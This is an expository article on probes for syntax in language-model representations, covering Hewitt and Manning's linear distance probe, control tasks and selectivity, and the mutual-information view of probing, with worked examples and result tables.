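# How expressive a probe should be: mutual information, description length and linear syntax-distance probes

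## Probes, syntax trees as distances, and the quantities used to judge them

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal vectors of a neural network. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. Researchers have probed language models for parts of speech, word forms, sentence length and grammatical structure. When a probe predicts a property well on sentences outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the network's vectors encode that property.

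How safe that conclusion is depends on the probe. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues point out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) that a sufficiently expressive model with enough training data could learn any task. Its success as a probe would then reveal nothing about the vectors. A probe's expressivity is the range of functions it can represent, and researchers disagree about how much to allow. On one view, a probe estimates an amount of information, so the most accurate probe is the best one, however large. Other researchers penalize the probe for its complexity, or count only the information that a specified kind of reader could use. Much of the debate concerns one example, a probe for syntax trees. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) fitted a single linear map to a language model's word vectors and found that distances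 between the mapped vectors approximated distances between words in the sentence's tree.

### One sentence as vectors and as a tree

A language model turns each word in a sentence such as "The old cat slept" into a vector, a list of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec stored one fixed vector per word. In later models the vector depends on the whole sentence, as *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanies the 2019 paper, explains. This vector is called the word's contextual representation. BERT-large, a network that Google trained to fill in missing words, computes 1,024 numbers for every word at each of its 24 layers, but the numbers do not visibly form a tree.

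A linguist might describe the same sentence with a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to the word it modifies or completes. The root is "slept". "Cat" attaches to it as its subject, and "The" and "old" attach to "cat", which makes three edges for four words. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them.

| | The | old | cat | slept |
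|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **old** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **cat** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **slept** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Even in this short sentence, syntactic distance differs from word order, since "The" and "old" are adjacent but two edges apart in the tree. The difference can be much larger. In the essay's example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" comes directly before "was" but is four edges from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one edge from "was". A model predicting how the story continues could use this difference, since it is the chef who is out of food.

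The distance table contains the whole undirected tree. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree, and counting the edges between each pair of words in the tree recovers the table. Hall Maudslay and colleagues prove that this correspondence is exact. The distances omit the direction and type of each edge, so they cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", as Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues note in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). Hewitt and Manning dealt with direction by fitting a second probe, which predicts each word's depth in the tree.

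### The linear distance probe

Write hᵢ for the contextual representation of the i-th word, and let B be a matrix with k rows and as many columns as the vectors have entries. The linear distance probe, which its inventors called the structural probe, predicts the syntactic distance between words i and j as

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe computes the squared distance between two vectors by subtracting one from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and adding up the squares of the k resulting numbers. The entries of B are the probe's only parameters. For BERT-large, a B with 64 rows has 65,536 entries, and a square B, which Hewitt and Manning allowed in their main results, has a little over a million.

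The probe must use the same B for every sentence, so a successful fit means that the geometry of one part of the vector space follows syntax throughout the corpus. This is much stronger than claiming that some procedure can extract a tree from each sentence.

Training needs a corpus in which every sentence already has an annotated tree. Gradient descent then looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

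where s runs over the sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the true syntactic distance. The inner sum covers all |s|² ordered pairs of words, so dividing by |s|² turns it into an average and keeps long sentences from dominating.

For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts the distances between words, which are then usually turned into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word already in the tree and a word outside it. Suppose a probe gives the following values for "The old cat slept" (the numbers are invented).

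| Pair | True distance | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The – old | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The – cat | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The – slept | 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| old – cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| old – slept | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| cat – slept | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The shortest link from "The" goes to "old" (0.9). The shortest link from either of those words to a new one joins "old" to "cat" (0.8), and the next joins "cat" to "slept" (1.1). The predicted tree is therefore a chain in word order, with two correct edges and one wrong edge. The distance errors add up to 2.0. Each pair counts in both orders, so this sentence contributes 4.0/16 = 0.25 to the loss.

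### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it consistently worked better, but they left open why it did. Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

Ordinary straight-line distance cannot match the tree distances in the example, however many dimensions are used. The word "cat" is 1 away from each of the other three words, and those three are 2 away from one another. To match these distances, "The", "cat" and "old" would have to lie on one line with "cat" in the middle, because 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for "The", "cat" and "slept". But then "old" and "slept" would both be one unit from "cat" on the side away from "The", which puts them at the same point, with a distance of 0 instead of 2.

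Squared distance removes the obstacle. Give every edge its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, place the root at the origin, and place each remaining word at the sum of the edges on its path from the root. With the edges in the order slept–cat, cat–The, cat–old, the coordinates are:

- slept = (0, 0, 0)
- cat = (1, 0, 0)
- The = (1, 1, 0)
- old = (1, 0, 1)

The difference between "The" and "old" is (0, 1, −1), whose squared length is 2. The difference between "The" and "slept" is (1, 1, 0), with squared length 2, and between "The" and "cat" it is (0, 1, 0), with squared length 1. All six pairs agree with the table. The construction works for any tree, because subtraction cancels the edges shared by the two paths from the root and leaves only the edges between the two words. If m edges remain, the words are separated by m unit steps, each at right angles to the others, so by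 Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is m. Attaching "soundly" to "slept" adds a fourth coordinate. The difference between "The" and "soundly" is then (1, 1, 0, −1), whose squared length is 3, the number of edges between them.

Embedding the tree of an n-word sentence so that squared distances equal tree distances needs n − 1 dimensions, so a map into 64 dimensions has room for an exact tree of up to 65 words. Coenen and colleagues also show that no power below 2 works for all trees. Suppose c words each lie at distance 1 from a central word. In any arrangement, some pair of the outer words is at most √(2 + 2/(c − 1)) apart. This bound is 1.73 for three outer words and approaches √2 as c grows. The outer words are 2 apart in the tree, and the smallest power that raises √2 to 2 is the square.

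In a space of many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so if each word's vector equals its parent's vector plus a random step of about unit length, squared distances come out close to path lengths in the tree. A network could therefore produce this format easily, but that isn't evidence that BERT does. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's map to BERT-large and measured the edges, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others. In an ideal tree, every edge would have a squared length of 1.

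The square matters only for training. Taking the square root of every predicted value doesn't change the order of the pairs, so it doesn't change the minimum spanning tree or either of the scores below.

### Two scores and the results of 2019

The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that the predicted tree recovers. The hypothetical probe above recovers two of three edges, or 67%.

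The distance Spearman (DSpr) is calculated for each word as the rank correlation between its true and predicted distances to the other words. In the example (leaving out each word's zero distance to itself), this correlation is 0.87 for "slept" and exactly 0 for "The", whose nearest word in the probe's predictions is one of its farthest in the tree. Hewitt and Manning averaged these correlations over sentences of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Unlike UUAS, which depends on the probe finding the directly linked pairs, DSpr depends on all pairs, including words at opposite ends of the tree.

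Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English newspaper text, and fitted a separate probe to each layer of each model. The models were ELMo, which is a recurrent network, and two sizes of BERT.

| Source of the distances | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0 (word vectors without context) | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Weighted average of layer-0 vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 |
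| Layer-0 vectors through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The first four rows are baselines. The chain uses no vectors. The weighted average gives each word a vector that averages the vectors of all the words in the sentence, with weights that halve for each step of distance. The untrained recurrent layer is as wide as ELMo's layers but has random weights, so it mixes context into the vectors without having learned how. ELMo's trained layer scores 17 UUAS points higher than this untrained layer, and BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher. Neither model had received a tree as input or as a training target.

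These models are old, but the probe is still used. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, fitted it with 64 rows to 13 text-generating models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that the probe is biased towards linking words that are close together. In their controlled sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ordinary text the probe still did far better than the raw vectors, but this advantage disappeared on very deeply nested structure.

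Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately in five models. The link between a verb and its passive auxiliary ("was" in "was sold") scored near the top, while the link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause ("burned because I forgot") scored lowest, although the two are about equally common in the corpus. A probe with a UUAS of 80 can therefore recover more than four fifths of some kinds of edge and less than four fifths of others.

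### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

UUAS and DSpr apply to trees. The dispute over how expressive a probe should be is mostly about quantities from information theory, which apply to any property and are measured in bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a property before anyone has looked at the representation. For a property T with possible values t, it is H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t). For example, T could be whether an edge joins two neighbouring words. The chain baseline's score implies that an edge joins about half of such pairs in the Penn Treebank. If it were exactly half, the entropy would be 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss.

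Now suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the representation R of the pair takes only two values, "near" and "far", each half the time. Among "near" pairs 90% have an edge, and among "far" pairs 10% do. The uncertainty that remains once R is known, the conditional entropy H(T | R), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

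This definition allows the relation between representation and property to be arbitrarily complex. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes that the computation needed to extract the property from the representation has no direct effect on the value.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real vectors, so a probe produces its own estimates, q(t | r). The natural way to grade them is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q over the correct answers, which researchers ordinarily minimise when they train a classifier as a probe. Three probes for the toy example all pick the likelier answer every time and differ only in how much probability they give it.

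| Probability on the likelier answer | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | 1 bit minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.522 | 0.478 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |

Only the first probe, which uses the true probabilities, has a cross-entropy equal to the conditional entropy. The others have higher cross-entropies because they are too confident or not confident enough, and no probe can have a lower one. The last column is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound tightens as the probe improves. Accuracy does not measure these differences. The linear distance probe predicts distances rather than probabilities, so it has no cross-entropy unless someone adds a rule for converting distances into probabilities.

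### The tree in the vectors or the parser in the probe

Hewitt and Manning intended their baselines to check that the probe cannot simply learn to parse from any informative vectors. The check is only partly convincing. ELMo's layer 0 contains no information about word order, so a probe of any size would struggle with it, and its low score is weak evidence about what a linear map can learn. The untrained recurrent layer is a better comparison because the probe family and vector width are the same, so ELMo's 17-point lead over it must come from what ELMo learned in training. But the untrained layer also scores 11 points above the plain chain, even though it had learned nothing about how words combine. Some of that gain must come from the annotated trees used to fit B.

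A more expressive probe makes the score harder to interpret. Hewitt and Manning thought that a deep neural network in place of B would almost certainly parse more accurately, but it is not obvious whether the extra points would come from the representation or the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked more generally whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes the structure or only that the probe has learned the task. To find out, they proposed control tasks, whose random labels only the probe itself can learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the question as a false dichotomy, because it considers learning the task from a representation to be the same thing as the representation's encoding the structure. If that is right, there is no point in asking how much of the 82.5 comes from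 BERT and how much from the million numbers in B. Otherwise, the score needs a correction, and the size of that correction has to be determined.

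## The case for simple probes

Using a probe too simple to compute much itself is one way to make sure that its score reflects the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. Fitting one is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

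Alain and Bengio start from the fact that each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the correct class than that layer did. If probes measured only information, their accuracy would stay level or fall with depth, but Alain and Bengio found that it rose. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the linear probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. They concluded that networks turn information into a form that is easy to compute with. To illustrate this, they printed a photograph of a lion next to a dump of raw computer code for it, which contains more information but wouldn't let a person react to the lion in time, as the photograph would.

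A linear probe is a natural test of whether a network can easily use a property, because the network's own last step is a linear classifier. In BERT, each attention layer begins by multiplying the word vectors by matrices, so the next layer can easily extract any property that a linear map can isolate, though it may not use it. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, mention translation systems that often produced the wrong tense even though a classifier could read the right one from their vectors.

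The second argument for simple probes is that an expressive probe might learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanies the paper by Hewitt and Liang, illustrates this with a camera. A neural network can learn to classify a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify.

A linear map also let Hewitt and Manning test a precise claim about the vector space, and so ask how many dimensions the tree takes up. Their probe's accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 or 128 rows, and Vigneaux and colleagues still use 64.

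### How control tasks work

The case for simple probes assumes that a simple probe cannot learn much by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested this assumption with control tasks, whose labels are random, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them.

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, drawing common tags more often to match the real task. Every occurrence of a word received the same tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe trained on examples of "cat" can tag it correctly in a new sentence, but only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. For words that did not occur in training, it can only guess.

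In dependency edge prediction, the probe picks each word's parent from among the words of the sentence. A fixed position such as "word 7" would not exist in shorter sentences, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

| Word | True parent | Rule drawn | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | last word | slept |
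| old | cat | itself | old |
| cat | slept | first word | The |
| slept | none (root, not scored) | first word | The |

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity does well on the linguistic labels and badly on the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on ELMo's first trained layer. They used a linear probe for tags and a bilinear probe for edges, which scores word j as the parent of word i by computing hⱼᵀAhᵢ with a single matrix A. For both tasks they also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The rows marked "tuned" show probes whose settings they picked by hand to raise selectivity without losing much accuracy.

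| Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags), bilinear (edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
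| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The tagging results favour simple probes. A hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones, so most of its capacity is unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. Finding good settings took a search. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) claims that measuring codelength instead makes this search unnecessary.

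The results for edges are less favourable. The bilinear probe learned 82.4% of the random attachments, so it can memorise. Its matrix has about a million entries, as many as the square matrix B of the linear distance probe, so the distance probe may not be much more selective. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7, from the 6.6 given in Hewitt and Liang's table. (Their text gives 16.7 for the version without dropout.) After tuning, the MLP with two hidden layers was still 1.8 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about trees, and they allow that an MLP tuned for selectivity may sometimes be the better choice. They recommend selective probes, which in their experiments were usually linear or bilinear.

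### Two examples of misleading probes

Hewitt and Liang compared the tagging errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs to show how an unselective probe could mislead. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank tags "rental" as an adjective. But they often tagged singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined separate signals for names and plural endings into a distinction that ELMo does not make.

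Their other example compares layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first trained layer (97.2) than from its second (96.6), which seems to show that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier for the probe to extract there. With an MLP, accuracy is slightly lower on the second layer (97.0) than on the untrained recurrent layer (97.1), which might suggest that training contributed nothing. But the MLP's selectivity is 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on the untrained one, so it probably relies less on word identity in the trained network. According to the accompanying essay, selectivity only reopens the question of which of ELMo's two layers is better.

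In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues see both examples as reasons to use a stronger probe. The more complex probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so they expect it to misrepresent the vectors less often. If an MLP finds no difference between ELMo and an untrained network, they would try a better MLP. If a linear probe does find a difference, they think it shows only that the information is more accessible in ELMo.

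The differences in accuracy are too small to decide between these readings. In tagging, the MLP leads the linear probe by 0.1 points, and the linear probe scores 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained one. Higher overall accuracy also doesn't resolve the worry about "Systems", because a probe can make fewer errors in total and still draw some distinctions that the network does not. On the layers, the two sides are mostly asking different questions. Someone who asks how accessible the parts of speech are will care about the difference that Pimentel and colleagues set aside.

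### What control accuracy measures

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that stores the label of every word in the training data and gives every new word the most common label. If 3% of the test words were new and the most common label covered 15% of them, the table would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. Yet the table has no learned parameters, so control accuracy measures how well a probe memorises words and is not a general measure of its complexity.

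The objection overlooks that a probe, unlike a lookup table, receives a vector instead of the word itself and has to work out which word the vector stands for. How hard that is depends on the network. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe has a control-task accuracy (calculated here as accuracy minus selectivity) of 76% with the untrained recurrent layer, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. The network therefore affects how easily the probe learns the random labels, even though the network cannot have learned them itself.

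This can make selectivity a misleading way to rank probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated that it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that the method wrongly assumes control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

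Pimentel and colleagues then question penalising memorisation, since learning a language includes memorising its words. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, an important feature of real language, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has only one control label. They instead propose control functions, which remove information from the vectors and leave the labels unchanged. Speakers do memorise words, but a probe memorises them from the treebank, after the network's training has ended. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label every vector for "walk" as a verb, whatever the word's role in the sentence. That probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network distinguishes verbs from nouns. Pimentel and colleagues can accept this only if they give up their claim that learning a task is the same as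 finding it encoded.

Researchers still use the method, and some have adapted it to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

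High selectivity rules out the shortcut that the control was built to detect, but the probe may use others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### When a linear probe fails

Saphra and Lopez raise a different objection to linear probes, which applies even if the probes never memorise anything. Training does not require a network's middle layers to make parts of speech or trees linearly readable, so when a linear probe fails, the property may still be there in another form. Alain and Bengio had already noted that training pushes only the last layer towards linear separability, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to the linear distance probe in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*,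 because they see no prior reason for BERT to store syntax linearly.

Saphra and Lopez give an example in which a simple neural network probe cannot find a word's tag in the input layer but can find it in a recurrent layer. The input layer may still encode the tag, but in a way that only the recurrent layer can decode, because it has a context vector and the probe doesn't. The example therefore doesn't show that the tag depends heavily on context.

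They prefer to compare a language model's vectors directly with those of a separately trained tagger, and do not recommend more powerful probes as the remedy. A complex probe's score depends on its architecture, so in their view it neither strictly measures information nor shows how the vectors are organised.

Their objection limits what a linear probe can show but does not make it useless. If a linear probe succeeds and beats its baselines and controls, the representation contains the property in a form that is easy to use. Failure rules out only that form. This also affects comparisons between layers, because a lower score may mean that a layer stores the property differently rather than storing less of it.

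### Controls for whole trees

Hewitt and Manning did not run a control task on the linear distance probe, and White and colleagues think no existing control task would suit it. They argue that control tasks assign labels to word types, whereas a syntax tree belongs to a whole sentence.

Hewitt and Liang's edge control covers a syntactic task, but it can't serve as a control for the distance probe because it does not produce trees. In the control answers for "The old cat slept" above, "The" and "slept" attach to each other and "old" attaches only to itself. No path leads from "old" to any other word, so the distance between them is undefined and the probe has nothing to fit. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that their control does not define trees, which didn't matter for their purposes because they scored each word's parent separately. White and colleagues are therefore right about the distance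 probe, though not about syntactic probes in general.

Other researchers have extended control tasks towards trees. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) probes for the lowest phrase that contains two given words, and its control gives a random label to each pair of word types. There are many more pairs than words, so this control is harder to memorise, and a low score on it is weaker evidence that the probe is selective. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) fits distance probes to randomly generated trees to check whether the probe overfits its training sentences. In Hewitt and Liang's controls, memorising words also helps the probe on the test data, but if the random trees are unrelated to the words, memorisation can't help it on new sentences.

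A word-type control for whole trees seems possible. One could give every word type a random rank, make the highest-ranked word in each sentence the root, and attach every other word to the nearest word that outranks it, with ties going to the earlier word. The result is always a tree, because following the attachments upwards leads to the root. The tree depends only on the words and their order, so a probe could memorise the ranks and use them on new sentences. A linear distance probe's UUAS on these trees would give some idea of how much of its 82.5 on BERT-large could come from memorising words.

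## The mutual-information case for the most accurate probe

Control tasks correct a probe's score for what the probe could have learned by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reject that correction in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (ACL 2020). They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information I(T; R) between a property T and a representation R. A probe that predicts badly gives a bad estimate, so they recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

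### Why a better probe gives a tighter bound

Let p(t | r) be the true probability of label t given vector r, q(t | r) the probe's estimate of it, and C the probe's cross-entropy. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits each term of the cross-entropy in two:

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

The average of the first part is the conditional entropy H(T | R). For a given vector, the average of the second part is Σ p log₂(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Write D for its average over all vectors. Then

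C = H(T | R) + D

D is never negative. Since log₂ x is at most (x − 1)/ln 2, the sum Σ p log₂(q/p), which is minus the divergence, is at most Σ (q − p)/ln 2. That last sum is zero, because the values of p and the values of q each add up to 1. The divergence is zero only if the probe gives every label its true probability. Substituting C − D for H(T | R) in the definition of mutual information gives

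I(T; R) = H(T) − C + D ≥ H(T) − C

In the earlier example of neighbouring words, the divergence is 0.053 bits for the probe that gave the more likely answer a probability of 0.80, and 0.208 bits for the overconfident probe.

H(T) and I(T; R) do not depend on the probe, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy always gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues make this point under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better", which slightly overstates it. A larger probe family contains closer approximations to p, but a large probe trained on a few thousand words may overfit and do worse on new sentences than a small one. Probes should therefore be compared by their cross-entropy on text outside the training set, and a linear probe can have the lowest.

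Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) applied this rule in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They looked for the neurons in multilingual BERT that encode grammatical properties such as number and tense, covering 29 combinations of property and language. They ranked competing probes by their estimates of mutual information and treated the one with the highest estimate as the best. Most of their probes were linear, and the non-linear ones they tried had a modest advantage.

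### Does a low cross-entropy have two possible causes?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equation to defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. They rearrange it as C = H(T) − I(T; R) + D and write that C can be low either because the representation is rich in information about the property, which makes the mutual information I(T; R) high, or because the probe has learned the task, which makes the divergence D low.

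But a low divergence alone cannot produce a low cross-entropy. If the vectors contained no information about the property, C would be at least H(T), however well the probe had learned. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right about a single representation, since a cross-entropy half a bit below H(T) guarantees at least half a bit of mutual information.

The rearranged equation matters more when researchers compare two representations. Suppose H(T) is 1 bit, representation A contains 0.60 bits of information about the property, and B contains 0.50. If the probes' divergences are 0.15 bits for A and 0.02 for B, the cross-entropies are 0.55 and 0.52, so B looks better even though it contains less information.

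Hewitt and Liang worried about how the probe learns which vectors go with which labels, and neither side's equation captures this. Mutual information is defined using the true p(t | r), so it doesn't account for the fact that a real probe has to learn this distribution from an annotated corpus.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's result needs a baseline. Theirs rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind Alain and Bengio's point that no layer can contain more information than the one before it. For any function c,

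I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A control function is a function c chosen to discard a particular kind of information. The ones in the paper discard context by mapping a contextual representation to the word it represents, then looking up a fixed vector for that word. Every occurrence of "love" therefore gets the same vector, whether it is used as a noun or a verb.

The gain is the information that the control function removes:

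G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Suppose that "love" is a noun 60% of the time and a verb otherwise. Its fixed vector leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the tag. If BERT's vectors identify the tag in every sentence, the gain for "love" is 0.971 bits. The gain is zero for a word that always has the same tag. The overall gain is the average over all the words in the text. Pimentel and colleagues show that it equals the conditional mutual information between T and R given c(R), which is the information about T that R contains beyond what is in c(R).

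To estimate the gain, they train one probe on the original vectors and another on the controlled ones, then subtract the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. The probes share no parameters, so each can predict as well as possible from its own vectors.

### Results for eleven languages

The experiment used multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages, and treebanks for English and ten other languages. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. The other was to predict the label of a dependency edge, such as subject or object, from the vectors of the two words it joins. This second task is easier than parsing because the probe does not have to identify which words are connected.

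Pimentel and colleagues used two main control functions. One looked up a word's vector in fastText, which stores one vector per word. The other, "one-hot", gave each word its own random vector, which was then trained along with the probe. For every estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set, and reported its cross-entropy on the test set.

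English parts of speech have an entropy of 3.61 bits. Of this, 0.23 bits remain given BERT's vectors and 0.39 given fastText's, so the estimated gain is 0.16 bits. English dependency labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits, of which 0.45 remain with BERT and 1.00 with fastText. The estimated gain of 0.55 bits is 12.2% of the entropy, the highest share in the experiment with fastText as the control. The table gives the results for all the languages in bits. Some gains differ by 0.01 bits from the difference between the rounded entries.

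| Language | Tags: left with BERT | Tags: left with fastText | Tags: gain over fastText | Tags: gain over one-hot | Labels: gain over fastText | Labels: gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
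| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

BERT beats fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words are not very ambiguous and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor task for studying context. They also conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline. That percentage is small partly because it is measured against the total entropy, and knowing the word removes most of that entropy. BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty about English dependency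 labels that fastText leaves.

### Where the negative gains come from

In Basque the estimated gain for parts of speech is −0.06 bits. Taken literally, discarding the context added information, which the data-processing inequality forbids. The explanation lies in the two probes' divergences. If D belongs to the probe on BERT's vectors and D′ to the probe on the controlled vectors, then

estimated gain = G + D′ − D

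The estimate is negative whenever the BERT probe's divergence exceeds the fastText probe's by more than the true gain. If the true gain in Basque were 0.05 bits, the BERT probe's divergence would have to be 0.11 bits larger. This is plausible, because fastText always gives "love" the same vector, while BERT gives it a different one in every sentence, and a probe has to learn from limited training data that these all belong to the same word.

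The same equation shows that the true gain is at most the estimate plus D and at least the estimate minus D′. D and D′ are unknown, so these limits cannot be calculated. A positive estimate is subject to the same errors as a negative one, so neither the 0.16 bits for English tags nor the "at most 12%" is a bound on the true gain.

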